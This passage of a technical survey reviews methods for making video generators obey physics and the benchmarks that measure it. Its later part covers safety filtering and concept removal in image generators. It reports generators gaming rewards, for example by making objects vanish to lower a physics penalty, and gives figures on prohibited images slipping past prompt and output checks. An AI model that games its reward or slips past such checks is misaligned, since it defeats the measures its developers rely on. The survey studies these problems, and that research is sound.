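| Without the acceleration rule | 0.111 | 0.115 | 0.279 | 3.33 | 0.25% |
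| PISA, optical flow | 0.104 | 0.118 | 0.280 | 2.72 | 7.61% |

The average gain covers these four measures and a fifth, the distance between object shapes. NewtonRewards lowered the acceleration error by 8.5%. Without the feature match, the error fell by almost 24%, but the model had learned to make objects disappear from the clips, so ranking the models by acceleration error alone would have put this one first.

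Under the simple rule, a correct fall scores zero, the same as a hidden object. Hiding the object probably still brings an advantage because the loss compares flow at fixed positions in the frame. As a small ball passes one pixel, the flow there may go 0, 4, 0, which gives a second difference of −8, so a correct fall incurs a penalty that an empty scene avoids. A realistic impact also breaks the rule if the clip shows the landing. An object dropped from 1.5 meters, the greatest height in the training clips, lands after 0.55 seconds, or about nine frames.

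The experiment also depends on a fixed camera and a static background, so that all the flow comes from the object. A moving camera would add flow everywhere. The rule also assumes that the object stays at about the same distance from the camera. If an object moves toward the camera at constant speed, for example through depths of 5, 4, 3 and 2 meters, perspective makes it seem to speed up, and the second difference is not zero.

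On 5,000 test clips with greater heights, faster throws, steeper ramps or altered friction, NewtonRewards still improved the five measures by 8.6% on average, but the motion remained far from accurate. Its acceleration error on these clips was 5.16, well above the 3.32 that the fine-tuned model had on familiar conditions before any reward training. After training, the generated object and the correct one shared only about 13% of the area they covered together.

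### Matching a simulated drop

In *PISA Experiments*, Li, Michel and colleagues (2025) took a more direct approach and rewarded the generator for reproducing a known correct clip. They studied one task, generating a video of an object falling from a picture of it in midair. They fine-tuned Open-Sora 1.2 on 5,000 simulated drops and found that more clips did not help. A model with the same design but random starting weights did much worse, so the fine-tuning relied on what Open-Sora had already learned from ordinary video.

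In a second stage, the researchers compared each clip the model generated with the simulated one. They tried three rewards: overlap of the object's outline, similarity of optical flow, and similarity of estimated depth. They sent the reward's gradient back through every denoising step.

The models were tested on 361 real videos, filmed with phones on tripods, of objects dropped from an invisible wire. The average error in the object's position fell from 0.175 to 0.076 after fine-tuning, and to 0.067 with either the flow or the depth reward. The best of the other models tested, CogVideoX-5B, had an error of 0.138. Each reward mostly improved what it measured. With the flow reward, positions became more accurate, but on simulated clips with familiar objects, the overlap between the object's generated and actual outlines dropped from 0.165 to 0.122.

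The training covered objects 1 to 3 meters from the camera and drops of 0.5 to 1.5 meters. Outside those ranges, the error in landing time rose from 0.09 to 0.19 seconds, and the overlap of outlines fell from 0.155 to 0.049. Le and colleagues' results show a similar loss of accuracy outside the training conditions. Neither model seems to have learned a law of gravity that it can apply at any height and distance.

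Li, Michel and colleagues also tested whether the model produced different landing times in the right proportions. A single picture does not determine how long an object will take to fall, because a small object near the camera can look the same as a larger one that is higher up and farther away. The higher object takes longer to land, so a good model should produce a range of landing times. The researchers retrained the model on deliberately ambiguous scenes, worked out the correct distribution of times for each picture, and generated 128 clips from each of 50 pictures. The individual falls were consistent with a real object at some height and distance, but the distribution of landing times failed a statistical test for all 50 pictures. As with projection, every output can be valid while the distribution of outputs is wrong. This hardly matters for a film scene, but a robot that uses the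 clips to estimate when an object will land would get misleading odds.

### Real footage as the preferred example

Rewards that need a simulated copy of each scene are hard to extend to gymnastics or breaking glass. *PhyGDPO* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses preference pairs instead. The preferred clip is real footage, which always obeys physics, and the generator makes the rejected clips from the same caption.

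The method builds its training set in three steps:

1. A multimodal model searches one million captioned videos for visible forces and interactions, and keeps 135,000.
2. Software groups the clips by action, and a second judge model scores the clips in each group for physics and agreement with the caption.
3. The software draws about 17,000 clips, with more from the groups that score badly.

The loss starts from a model of group choice, in which the real clip competes with m generated ones:

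P(real clip wins) = exp(r_real) / [exp(r_real) + exp(r_1) + … + exp(r_m)]

Training on whole groups would take too much memory, so Cai and colleagues derive an upper bound that uses one generated clip at a time. This bound is the Diffusion-DPO loss with two additional weights, which depend on how badly the judge rated the rejected clip. With the paper's settings, a rejected clip with the worst possible rating initially has about 2.2 times the influence of one with the best rating.

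To avoid storing a separate reference model, the researchers train only a small set of added weights, known as LoRA, and switch them off when they need the reference. On a small version of Wan2.1, this cut memory use from 48.7 to 25.3 GB and slightly improved the results.

On the benchmark VideoPhy2, a clip passes if an automatic judge gives it at least 4 out of 5 for both physical common sense and agreement with the prompt. Training raised the pass rate of the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1 from 12.9% to 16.3%, and from 1.1% to 5.0% on hard actions. The paper calls the second change a 4.5-fold improvement, but 95% of the hard clips still failed. The pass rate depends heavily on the judge. When Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the clips under the same rules, 41% of the original model's clips passed, compared with 55% of the trained model's.

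A study with 104 participants confirmed the direction of the change. When asked which clip better followed physical laws, participants chose the trained model's over the original's 86.5% of the time. All the study's percentages are whole multiples of 1/104, which suggests that each person voted once per comparison. If so, the margin of error would be about 7 points rather than the paper's 2.4, which is still much smaller than the trained model's lead.

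Real footage guarantees that the preferred example is correct, but it does not guarantee that the model learns correct physics, although Cai and colleagues say it does. A real clip also differs from a generated one in texture, lighting and camera noise, and the loss does not indicate which difference matters. Some of the training may therefore have improved general realism. The rejected clips did contribute something, though. On the small Wan2.1, supervised training on the real clips alone raised the pass rate for hard actions from 1.2% to 1.7%, while the full method raised it to 4.4%.

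### Training the reasoner and the generator together

Some recent video models contain a language model that interprets the prompt and a generator that draws the frames. Either part can cause a physical error. The language model may not predict that a heavy ball will stop at an obstacle, or the generator may be unable to draw the collision that the language model describes.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Physical Reasoning and Video Generation via Coupled Reinforcement Learning*, train both parts of NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano at once and call the result CoDance. Each round works as follows:

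1. The language model, or reasoner, studies the first frame and writes several versions of the prompt, each describing what should happen physically.
2. The generator makes several clips from each version.
3. Software compares every clip with the real continuation of the scene. One reward measures where and when things move and how close the pixels are, and another tracks points to compare their distances over time.
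4. The generator learns from comparisons among clips with the same prompt, and the reasoner from comparisons among the average scores of its prompts.

Suppose prompt A yields clips scoring 0.4 and 0.6, and prompt B yields clips scoring 0.7 and 0.9. The generator learns to prefer the 0.6 clip for prompt A and the 0.9 clip for prompt B. Training discourages the 0.7 clip, even though it scored higher than both clips from A, because that advantage came from the better prompt. The reasoner gets the credit for the better prompt, since B's clips average 0.8 and A's average 0.5.

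The researchers measured the results on Physics-IQ Verified, a benchmark that compares generated continuations with films of real experiments. All the reinforcement learning variants in the table started from the fine-tuned model and used the same rewards and amount of training.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 34.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 37.6 |
| Generator only | 39.3 |
| Reasoner only | 42.0 |
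| Reasoner, then generator | 44.2 |
| Both together | 48.3 |

Training the reasoner alone helped more than training the generator alone, so part of the original model's weakness came from its instructions. Joint training beat sequential training by 4.1 points, plausibly because the reasoner also encodes the prompt for the generator, so any change to the reasoner alters the generator's input. When Hu and colleagues gave the final generator the same prompts but the original encoder, the score fell from 48.3 to 45.4.

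The first reward uses nearly the same measures as the benchmark, which would inflate the gain if the model had learned to exploit them. However, scores from a separate judge model, which played no part in the reward, also rose, from 31.7 for the original model to 42.3 after fine-tuning and 61.4 for CoDance. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that each scene has only one real continuation, so the reward can penalize a clip that shows another physically possible outcome, such as a domino that falls to the other side. This would also push the model toward a narrow range of outcomes, the fault that PISA's test of landing times revealed.

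### Letting a simulator supply the motion

Another approach leaves the generator's knowledge of physics as it is. An external simulator calculates the motion, and the video model only has to make it look real. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RealWonder*, do this from a single photograph:

1. Software reconstructs the scene in three dimensions, including the hidden backs of objects.
2. A multimodal model assigns each object to one of six materials, such as cloth or liquid, and estimates properties such as density and friction. The user can correct these guesses.
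3. The user applies a force, a gust of wind or a robot gripper, and a physics solver calculates how everything moves.
4. The solver's output becomes optical flow and a rough preview of each frame.
5. The flow shifts the generator's starting noise so that the noise moves with the objects. The generator mixes the preview into this noise and finishes the picture in four denoising steps.

The system produces 13.2 frames per second at 480 × 832 pixels on one processor, fast enough for a user to push an object and watch the result.

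The simulated motion is exact only for the scene the simulator receives. If the multimodal model mistakes a rubber ball for a steel one, the solver will calculate the bounce of a steel ball. *Get the Next Moment Right* (2026) notes that these methods require a reconstructed scene, estimates of its physical parameters, and a solver configured for the materials involved. *Learning Explicit Physical Parameter Control and Benchmarking for Video Generation* (2026) adds that relying on a simulator limits the variety of motion and requires much engineering and tuning.

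Some systems check the simulation before generating any video. In *VeriPhy* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns a description into a scene for the simulator MuJoCo. A program then tests whether the simulated ball follows an arc, hits or misses its target as required, and stays in view. If a test fails, the language model receives a summary of the motion and revises the scene, up to three times. *PhysAgent* (2026) uses a similar loop to diagnose and repair the simulation.

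The last step remains a soft constraint in both cases. In *VeriPhy*, the simulation becomes a depth video, in which brighter pixels are closer to the camera. At each layer of the generator, the software adds a signal from this video to the internal state h:

h ← h + s W z

Here z is the encoded depth video, W a learned matrix and s the strength of the control. The generator still generates every pixel and can depart from the planned path. Xu, Zhu and colleagues therefore treat agreement with the control signal and physical validity as separate questions. *IMPACT* (2026) uses the simulated motion twice. It gives the generator a set of simulated paths as input, then applies a penalty during sampling when the object's region strays from its calculated position. This strengthens the control but does not make it exact.

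A physics simulator can also provide a reward for training. *PhyMotion* (2026) reconstructs people in generated clips as three-dimensional body models and places them in a simulator, which scores whether a real body could move that way. The score can reveal floating feet, for example, but it relies on an accurate reconstruction.

### Choosing the least surprising continuation

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, steer an unmodified generator with V-JEPA 2, the network that NewtonRewards uses for its feature match. Here V-JEPA 2 serves as a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will continue. Their method, WMReward, slides a window along the generated clip. At each position, V-JEPA 2 sees the first part of the window, typically eight frames, and predicts features for the next eight. The surprise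 is

average over all windows of (1 − cos(predicted features, actual features))

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of features point in the same direction, so a clip that continues exactly as predicted has a surprise of 0. If a ball passes through a wall, the clip should diverge from the prediction, which raises the surprise.

The researchers use low surprise as the reward in two ways. They generate several clips and choose the least surprising one, and they use the reward's gradient to guide denoising. The table shows results for MAGI-1, a model with 24 billion parameters, on the original Physics-IQ benchmark, where the model sees three seconds of a real experiment and generates the next five.

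| Method | Physics-IQ score | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One clip | 55.2 | 1× |
| One clip with guidance | 55.0 | 5× |
| Best of 16 | 60.3 | 16× |
| Best of 16 with guidance | 62.0 | 79× |

Guidance alone did not improve the score, and selection accounted for most of the gain. Generating one clip without guidance took 266 seconds on eight H200 processors, so generating sixteen in sequence would take about 71 minutes. Guiding all sixteen would take almost six hours and raise the score by another 1.7 points. When MAGI-1 started from a single frame, guidance lowered the best-of-16 score from 36.6 to 36.3. In tests with another generator, Feynman-Kac steering also did worse than simple selection. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to blurry early estimates, which lead the method to discard good candidates too soon.

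Two multimodal models were also asked to select clips by judging their physics, but on this task the clips each one chose scored slightly below a single unselected clip. The improvement from V-JEPA 2 therefore did not come just from having more clips to choose from.

In a human study on the same benchmark, annotators preferred the steered MAGI-1 clips for their physics in 54.9% of the comparisons that had a winner. The paper also reports 58.7% with ties counted as half a win. The two figures cannot both be right as defined, because counting ties this way can only bring the result closer to 50%. The preference is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

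The drawback of steering was clearer when the model generated video from text alone. With eight guided clips per prompt, the share of MAGI-1's clips that an automatic judge rated physically consistent rose from 25.0% to 33.1%, while the share that matched the prompt fell from 54.4% to 44.8%. V-JEPA 2 does not take the prompt as input, so its guidance can favor a predictable clip of the wrong event. Human annotators did not notice the decline in prompt matching for MAGI-1, though they saw a slight one for another generator. The researchers also report that V-JEPA 2 captures weight and friction only to a limited extent.

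In *GEOPHYS*, Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) tested V-JEPA 2 on IntPhys2, which contains pairs of clips in which one shows an impossible event. The model identified the impossible clip 57.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 96.4% for people, so surprise may track physics only loosely. *GEOPHYS* proposes a simpler selector that uses networks trained mostly on still images. It converts each frame into features and measures how smoothly these change, partly with the same second difference that NewtonRewards applies to optical flow.

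On Physics-IQ, this selector raised MAGI-1's score from 50.0 to 64.5 with 16 candidates, compared with 62.3 for V-JEPA 2. A perfect selector would have reached 72.9 with the same clips, so gains beyond that would require a better generator. Internò and colleagues emphasize that their selector is faster, but it saves only about half a second per clip, which is negligible when each clip takes minutes to generate.

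A preference for smooth change also has side effects. Selectors with higher Physics-IQ scores chose clips with less motion. Internò and colleagues interpret this as the removal of false motion, but a selector that simply favored calmer clips would produce the same pattern. Their measure also gives a clip the same score when it is played backward, so it would rate shards forming a glass as plausible as a glass breaking.

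## How well current video models obey physics

Many of the gains from physics training and steering were measured on Physics-IQ, which compares generated clips with film of real experiments. Comparison with real film is one of three ways to test a video model's physics, and each can miss a different kind of error.

Comparing generated video with real footage works for almost anything a camera can record, including splashes and melting. But, like CoDance's reward, this comparison penalizes any outcome that differs from the footage, even if it is physically possible.

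Another way is to measure a relation inside the generated video. Two balls dropped together from the same height must land together, whatever the camera distance or frame rate. This needs no real recording for comparison, but it tests only that relation, so two balls that fall together at half of Earth's gravity would pass.

The third way is to ask a person or a multimodal model whether the clip looks right. This works for any scene, but a smooth fall at the wrong acceleration can look natural.

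### Physics-IQ after an audit

Physics-IQ tests video models against footage of 66 experiments with solids, liquids, heat, light and magnets, each performed twice and filmed from three angles. A model continues each scene from a prompt and either one frame or three seconds of video. Software finds the pixels that change between frames in the generated video and compares them with those in the real footage in three ways: where things move, where and when they move, and where and how much they move. A fourth measure is the squared difference between the pixels of the two videos.

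*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited the benchmark and changed how it combines these measures. The new score divides each of the three overlaps by the overlap between the two real takes. It also divides the pixel error between the real takes by the pixel error of the generated clip. It caps each ratio at 1 and averages the four. For example, ratios of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.25 give a score of 34%, and the second real take would score 100%.

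The audit found unclear prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos (34.8%). Some described the experiment wrongly, and others left out information needed to predict the result. In 59 videos, the software also counted movement unrelated to the experiment. The paper reports that 57.6% of samples were corrected, but its counts give 54.5% when the 20 videos with both problems are counted once. The researchers also rewrote all the prompts to specify a fixed camera and rule out new objects or actions.

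| Model | Original score | Verified score |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |

Four of the 15 pairs of models changed order, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.46 (1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones). Better prompts alone doubled Sora 2's original score to 25.3, largely because its camera moved less. Its low original score was therefore partly due to how it responded to the prompts' wording. Removing the unrelated movement lowered Wan 2.2's score the most, by about four points. The new formula raised every score but left the ranking unchanged.

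Scores for closed models can also change over time. With the original prompts and scoring, Sora 2 scored 42.8 in a single run in October 2025, 13.5 in December and 12.7 in April 2026.

The Awomo-WM Team compared 17 models using the benchmark's snapshot of 16 September 2026. Its own model, described in *StrucPhysVideo* (2026), came first with 45.5%, 2.8 points ahead of Cosmos3-Super. Hu and colleagues reported 48.3 for CoDance, which was not in that comparison. Such small differences between papers are hard to interpret because Cosmos3-Nano, the model CoDance started from, scored 34.8 in Hu and colleagues' tests but 29.1 in the audit. All these models score less than half of what the second real take would.

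### Two objects under one law

Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, test relations between two objects in the same scene. In one test, two blocks of different mass slide down identical ramps. Mass cancels out, so they must arrive together. For each clip, the software measures two quantities F₁ and F₂ that should be equal, and calculates

S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|)

If one block takes 20 frames and the other takes 30, the score is 0.8. Clips in which the objects do not move in roughly the right direction score zero. For projectiles and collisions, the score is instead the share of scenes in which the correct object travels farther.

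The benchmark has 529 scenes and covers eight kinds of motion. The table shows four of these and the overall average.

| Generator | Friction | Gravity | Pendulum | Momentum | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2-14B | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Gemini Omni Flash | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Wan2.2-5B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
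| Cosmos-2.5-14B | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Cosmos-2.5-2B | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Real recordings | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

All six generators scored around 0.8 on VBench, a benchmark of visual quality, so a video that looks good doesn't necessarily have correct physics. Many of the low physics scores probably come from clips that lack the basic motion. In the collision test, for example, guessing which block moves farther would be right about half the time, but no model scored above 0.07.

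In tests by Thozhiyoor and colleagues, the larger Wan2.2 model scored twice as high on average as the smaller one, and the larger Cosmos model also improved on its smaller version. These averages contradict the paper's conclusion that larger models are not more physically consistent, though the gains were uneven. Both larger models did worse on momentum, and the larger Cosmos model scored 0.18 for bouncing, compared with 0.27 for the smaller one.

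### Forty measured tasks

In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) extend this kind of measurement to optics, liquids, melting and magnetism. Eight models each generated four videos for each of 40 tasks, 1,280 in total. A multimodal model first rates whether the objects stay consistent and the required events are visible. This rating makes up 15% of the score. The physics measurements make up the other 85%, but count only if the rating is at least 80 out of 100.

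Seedance 2.5 had the highest average at 57.8 out of 100, followed by MiniMax-H3 at 54.9 and Cosmos3-Super at 42.5. CogVideoX1.5 came last with 18.8. Animations designed to obey the tested laws averaged 97.5 on the physics part, so the software can recognize correct motion in simple scenes.

The first check rejected 43% of the videos for the ten hardest tasks and 11% for the fifteen easiest. When software cannot extract a required quantity from a video, the physics score is usually zero, so a zero does not always mean that the video broke a physical law. All eight models scored zero for physics on a task in which ice with a stone inside melts and the water level should fall.

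High scores can also mislead, because some tasks are scored more leniently than others. On most tasks, an error e gives a score of 1/(1 + e/a), where a varies by task and a larger a is more lenient. For free fall, a is 0.1, so an error of 0.1 halves the score, and the models averaged 26.6. For freezing water, a is 1. The ice should stand about 9% higher than the water did, but a clip showing no expansion would still get 92% for height and 100% for the container's unchanged width, for a physics score of about 96. So MiniMax-H3's total of 96.2, the best on this task, is not evidence that its ice expanded.

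### Models as judges of physics

Thozhiyoor and colleagues also tested multimodal models as judges. They showed the models clips that either obeyed or broke a physical law and asked them to pass or fail each one. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was right about 66% of the time (rounded to 67% in the paper's text), scoring 90% on springs but 47% on rolling cylinders. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 55% of the time and two Qwen models 50% and 54%, close to guessing. In both families, the larger model did worse.

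Gao and colleagues cite a similar result for GPT-5.5, which answered 88% of questions about objects in videos correctly but only 65% of questions about physics. Their own measurements matched one person's ranking of two videos 52% of the time, compared with 43% for a multimodal judge. Guessing would usually score below 50% because ties counted as a third answer. Even so, two people agreed only 57% of the time, so human judgments of physics are clearly noisy too.

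These errors matter when a judge supplies the training reward. Suppose a judge is right 66% of the time on both correct and incorrect clips, and one in five of a generator's clips is correct. Then only about a third of the clips the judge accepts would be correct. Training could still improve the generator if the errors were random, because each correct clip is about twice as likely to pass as an incorrect one. Systematic errors, such as accepting slow, smooth falls, are more harmful because they lead to reward hacking.

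Cai and colleagues' PhyGDPO limits this risk by always using real footage for its preferred clips. A reward can also use measured relations instead of the judge's verdict, but it must require the objects to move. In Gao and colleagues' sliding test, for example, two blocks that never move still receive 70% of the physics points.

### Changing one variable at a time

A prompt can specify physical conditions, such as the Moon's gravity, but a video can look plausible and still ignore them. *PHYSWEEP* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) prompted three open generators for a projectile under different gravities, then calculated the gravity in each video from the curve of the projectile's path. On simulated videos, the measurement software recovered the true gravity almost exactly.

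Changing the requested value of a physical property, such as gravity or bounciness, had no detectable effect on the generated videos. With one random seed, CogVideoX-5B produced a gravity of about 11.4 m/s² whether the prompt asked for 5 or 15, and with another seed it produced about 7.1. The average of the two, 9.25, is close to Earth's 9.8, although neither clip is. Another generator, DynamiCrafter, made balls bounce back with almost no loss of speed, whatever bounciness the prompt requested.

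Only five of the eight combinations of model and physical quantity with enough usable clips gave clear evidence that the seed determined the physics. Ten of the 18 combinations had no measurable clips in the normal range of values, in some cases because the videos were too short to show a full oscillation. The generators are also older, and the simple drawn scenes are unlike most of their training footage.

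*PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including several recent ones, on scenes with household objects. It measures each clip by replaying the scene in a simulator with different values of gravity, friction or starting speed until the motion matches. On physically correct videos, this method has errors of 1% to 4%. The lowest errors among the generators were 74% for gravity, 69% for friction and 54% for speed. Given a prompt for the Moon's gravity, about 1.6 m/s², MiniMax-H3 produced a clip that matched 11.8 m/s².

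These errors reflect both wrong motion and missing motion, because an unmeasurable result can count as a 100% error. Human annotators judged 96% of MiniMax-H3's videos measurable, but only 23% of CogVideoX-1.5's.

The researchers also used 51 pairs of conditions that should lead to opposite outcomes. In one pair, a slow book leaves a can on the table and a faster one tips it onto a shelf. A model that produces the same outcome every time is right on half the single conditions but never on a whole pair. PhysRVG showed this pattern. Almost nothing moved in its clips, and it scored 50% near the point where the outcome changes and 0% on pairs. With the standard prompts, MiniMax-H3 scored 67% near that point and 23% on pairs, compared with the roughly 45% expected on pairs if its successes on the two conditions were independent.

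The 14-billion-parameter Wan2.2 scored highest on pairs, at 42%, when prompts described the expected outcome. No model exceeded 12% when prompts did not describe it.

### Knowledge that models may fail to show

Thozhiyoor and colleagues conclude that video models have learned how the world looks but not the laws behind it. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can learn a law and still fail to apply it. Li, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned six image-to-video models on 5,206 clips of a lamp swinging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The training used only the ordinary flow-matching loss, with no reward or penalty for physics.

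A real pendulum's period increases with the angle of its swing and is 7.1% longer at 60° than at 10°. The terms behind this effect accounted for only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in training. Five of the six models still reproduced the effect when they started from two seconds of correct swinging. Only Wan2.2 reproduced it from a single frame of a lamp released at a large angle, and it did so with three of four random seeds. HunyuanVideo-1.5 left a lamp released at 60° motionless in the air.

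Li, Wang and colleagues explain that predicting a swing requires both position and velocity, and a single frame shows only position. A video may therefore be wrong because the model started from the wrong state, rather than because it hasn't learned the relevant physical law. *Principia*, *PhysResponse* and *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* all start from a single frame, so they could underestimate what the models have learned. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, MAGI-1 scored much lower on Physics-IQ when given one frame than when given three seconds of video, but the longer input would also help a model that only continues the motion in its input.

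Other results suggest that general video models can learn these laws from suitable footage but do not already contain them. Before fine-tuning, none of the six models produced a normal swing in 60 test cases. Two models trained from scratch on the same clips also learned the slower swing when given two seconds of motion, so the fine-tuning clips alone are enough to teach it. Pretraining did help with unfamiliar scenes. When a picture showed three lamps, the models trained from scratch merged them into one, while all six pretrained models kept them separate.

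### Whether physics training carries over

The models trained on falling objects with PISA's rewards and NewtonRewards became less accurate outside their training conditions. *PhysResponse* is a broader test because three of its ten models had extra training meant to improve physics or three-dimensional consistency. The table groups each of the three with the model it started from. Li, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the last model in the first group, PR-S, on their own simulated clips.

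| Model | Gravity error | Friction error | Speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2, 5 billion parameters | 95% | 130% | 86% |
| PhysRVG | 140% | 78% | 93% |
| VideoGPA | 87% | 101% | 91% |
| PR-S | 69% | 71% | 46% |
| Wan2.2, 14 billion parameters | 89% | 75% | 78% |
| PhysAlign | 94% | 74% | 63% |

Although PhysRVG was trained on rigid objects, its gravity and speed errors on these household scenes were larger than the original model's. Its friction error was lower, but this is weak evidence of better physics because its objects barely moved. VideoGPA and PhysAlign each improved on some measures and got worse on others.

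Li, Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning generalized better. They left four of their 20 interaction types out of training. On these four, the gravity error fell from 140% to between 40% and 69%, depending on the model version, and the speed error fell from 93% to between 13% and 16%. Errors in gravity and ramp friction also fell on real videos from another benchmark. On 100 scenes from PhysInOne, a separate set of simulated videos, PR-S scored higher for motion than two models that the PhysInOne team had fine-tuned on those scenes (3.14 against 2.88 for the better one).

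The four left-out types used familiar objects and the same ranges of values, and still involved solid things sliding, falling and colliding, so they test new arrangements of familiar mechanics rather than new phenomena such as flowing water or refracted light. More accurate motion also did not reliably produce the right outcomes. On the pairs with opposite outcomes, PR-S scored 15% with the standard prompts, compared with 0% for the original model. With more detailed prompts, the original model scored 8%, PR-S scored 10%, and a second fine-tuned version scored 5%.

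## Keeping prohibited content out

Companies that run image and video generators also enforce rules about what the output may depict. These rules exist only in words, so software can't measure a violation as it can when a video breaks the law of gravity. For example, OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* defines violent content as content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury". It has a separate category for content that does so "in graphic detail", but no formula determines when detail becomes graphic.

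Some rules depend on more than the picture, so the same clip can be allowed for one user and prohibited for another. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the video generator Sora 2 at launch blocked depictions of real people other than users who had consented, and applied stricter checks for users who might be under 18. Because there is no exact feasible set to project onto, developers train classifiers on examples. This gives only a soft constraint, as in the test with Mickey Mouse.

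### Four layers of protection

Companies usually combine several layers:

1. **Training data.** Developers filter out harmful material before training. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AlignGuard*, note that huge web collections such as LAION-5B still contain some of it after filtering. A model can also combine harmless things into a prohibited scene. In their example, knives in a kitchen are acceptable, but a scene of harassment with a knife is not.
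2. **The prompt.** A classifier or language model reads the request and refuses it if it seems to break a rule.
3. **The model.** Further training makes the generator less likely to draw prohibited content when a user asks for it.
4. **The result.** Another model examines the output before the user sees it. For Sora 2, this check covers video frames, audio transcripts and written descriptions of the scene.

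The last check also has to read any text in the picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that a bioweapons expert found a few generated infographics accurate enough to potentially help a novice, so the company added a rule for such images.

The same system card reports how many prohibited images two of the layers would have stopped. OpenAI generated images from prompts designed to break its rules, and a grader model judged ten times whether each image was prohibited. The table compares the standard mode with thinking mode, in which the model reasons before it draws and is trained to turn prohibited requests into harmless images.

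| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Prohibited images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by at least one | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

In standard mode, the prompt check alone would have missed 156 prohibited images, and the image check alone would have missed 87. Only 27 got past both, so each check caught most of what the other missed. If the two checks made unrelated errors, about 20 would have got past both.

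Thinking mode produced prohibited images less than a third as often, but the checks caught a smaller share of them. As a result, the checks missed prohibited content in nearly the same proportion of all images, 0.8% compared with 0.9%. The model's training probably prevents the obvious violations and leaves borderline cases, which are harder to detect. A classifier that is accurate in one system may therefore be less accurate in a system with a safer generator.

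Training a model not to produce prohibited content matters most when the developer releases the weights, because anyone who runs the model can then switch off the checks on prompts and outputs.

### Removing a concept

Concept removal retrains part of the model so that a prohibited request leads to the same prediction as a neutral one. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, examine methods that retrain only the text encoder, the network that turns a prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. Let T_0 be the original encoder and T_θ the copy in training. For an unsafe prompt p_u and a neutral counterpart p_s, training moves the new embedding toward the old embedding of the neutral prompt:

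T_θ(p_u) → T_0(p_s)

The denoiser stays the same. When a user asks for a bloody street fight, for example, the denoiser might receive roughly the numbers that used to mean two men in a street, and draw that instead. To protect harmless prompts p, training also minimizes

1 − average of cos(T_θ(p), T_0(p))

This keeps each harmless prompt's embedding pointing in nearly its original direction.

This protection appears to work better on common quality scores than on TIFA, a test made up of specific questions about the objects, counts, colors and relations in each picture. With DES, one of these methods, the FID score improved from 17.23 to 16.23 and the overall match with the prompt (CLIPScore) fell only from 26.5 to 25.5. When Yousaf and colleagues used TIFA, the original model scored 76.3, DES 71.6 and another method, Adv-Unlearn, 63.1. The score for DES fell most on prompts about food, by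 13%.

The researchers trace the loss to embeddings of harmless prompts moving closer together. The spread of these embeddings (their average squared distance from their mean) shrank to 80% of its original value with DES and to 72% with Adv-Unlearn. The denoiser may then be less able to distinguish "three golden retrievers" from "two golden retrievers". The small differences between related prompts can disappear even if each embedding stays close to its old position.

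Yousaf and colleagues therefore add two terms to DES. One penalizes any reduction in spread, and the other preserves the similarities between related prompts. The TIFA score rose to 75.4, close to the original model's, which supports their explanation but doesn't show which term mattered more. Across their safety tests, unsafe prompts succeeded 1.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.6% for the original model.

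Other removal methods also make models worse at generating harmless content. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) reports that UCE, Ediff and SHS considerably degrade pictures of other concepts, even though these methods train on examples of what the model should keep. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) notes that methods guided by reference images can suppress unrelated things with a similar shape or pose.

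The side effects also vary between generators. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) steers newer models away from unsafe content without retraining them. As the steering gets stronger, the match between images and harmless prompts declines only slightly for Flux1-Schnell but faster for Z-Image. The comparison uses a CLIP similarity score, which may miss the kind of damage that TIFA revealed.

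### Preference training with the unsafe image rejected

*Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) treats concept removal as preference training on pairs of safe and unsafe images. AlignGuard extends this approach to 723 harmful concepts in seven categories, such as violence and self-harm. For each pair, a language model writes an unsafe prompt and a safe version that removes only the unsafe element. The generator makes an image from each prompt, so the two images tend to have a similar layout and differ mainly in the prohibited part.

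The loss applies Diffusion-DPO to each pair twice. Let d(x, p) be the change in denoising error on image x with prompt p, relative to the reference model. With s for safe and u for unsafe, the loss is

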